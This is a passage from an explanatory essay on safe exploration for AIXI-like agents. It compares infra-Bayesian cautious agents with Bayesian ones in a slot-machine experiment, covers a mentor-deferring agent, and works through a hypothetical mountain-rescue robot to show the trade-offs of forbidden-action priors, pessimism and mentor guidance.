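*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) measures how much reward this kind of caution sacrifices in a much simpler setting. The paper's agent uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, which lets an agent plan for the worst of several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. The agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In a risky world, it sometimes loses 1,000 when it plays the 70% machine, which never happens in a safe world.

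Aryal and colleagues found that caution protects well against a bad prior but can perform much worse than a good one. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that put the risk at only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the cautious one, though adding Thompson sampling raised its catastrophe rate to 7.5%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent had no catastrophes, but its median loss compared with the best policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

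A universal agent faces the same trade-off with every new thing it might do. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a prior that allows for a very low reward, and it yields to a mentor whenever its expected value falls too far. The agent may never achieve a result that takes more skill than any of its mentors has.

Their agent also keeps learning by letting a mentor act at random times, which slowly become rarer. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a mentor acts on about 70% of steps around step one million and about 26% around step one billion, under the schedule in their main theorem.

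### A robot on a mountain

The mountain-rescue robot from *The Problem with AIXI* is as hard a case for a protective prior as for training by punishment, because the robot has to work at the edge of a drop.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a forbidden-set prior and sends it on 100 rescues. The numbers are invented. Each climber has an 80% chance of being within two metres of a drop. If the forbidden set covers every action within two metres of a drop, the robot never falls, but it rescues only about 20 climbers. It also never learns how to move near an edge, so its belief that edges are fatal never changes.

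A narrower set might cover only the movements that would make the robot fall. The designer then needs a program that recognises such a movement before the robot makes it. Suppose that each rescue near a drop includes one movement that looks useful but would be fatal, and that the program catches 99% of these. The robot now rescues about 68 climbers on average, but it has a 55% chance of falling before it finishes all 100 rescues.

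The designer could avoid writing this program by forbidding every action while the robot is in mid-air. A motion sensor can easily detect this. AIXI plans ahead, so it will avoid any step it expects to end in mid-air. But the robot then has to recognise the dangerous step itself. If it has never seen snow overhang a drop, it may take the snow for solid ground and discover its mistake only when it is falling and every action is forbidden.

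A pessimistic robot might avoid the overhanging snow without having seen any before. Suppose recognising such snow takes a 20-bit program and β is just high enough to keep the corresponding twin on the list. The list then also includes the twins for harmless events that take fewer bits to recognise, perhaps the first rescue in fog or the first climber in a red helmet. The robot will hold back from all of these, because β separates events by how simple they are, not how dangerous.

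A mentor can remove the robot's unnecessary caution one condition at a time. If the mentor guides the robot through a rescue in fog and the rewards continue, this refutes the twin that predicted zero reward after fog. The mentor never steps onto overhanging snow, so the twin that predicts zero reward after doing so is not refuted. The robot can then work in fog and near edges while still avoiding the snow, but someone has to go with it the first time it meets each new condition. A prior that already contained the mentor's knowledge of snow and fog would make those guided trips unnecessary.
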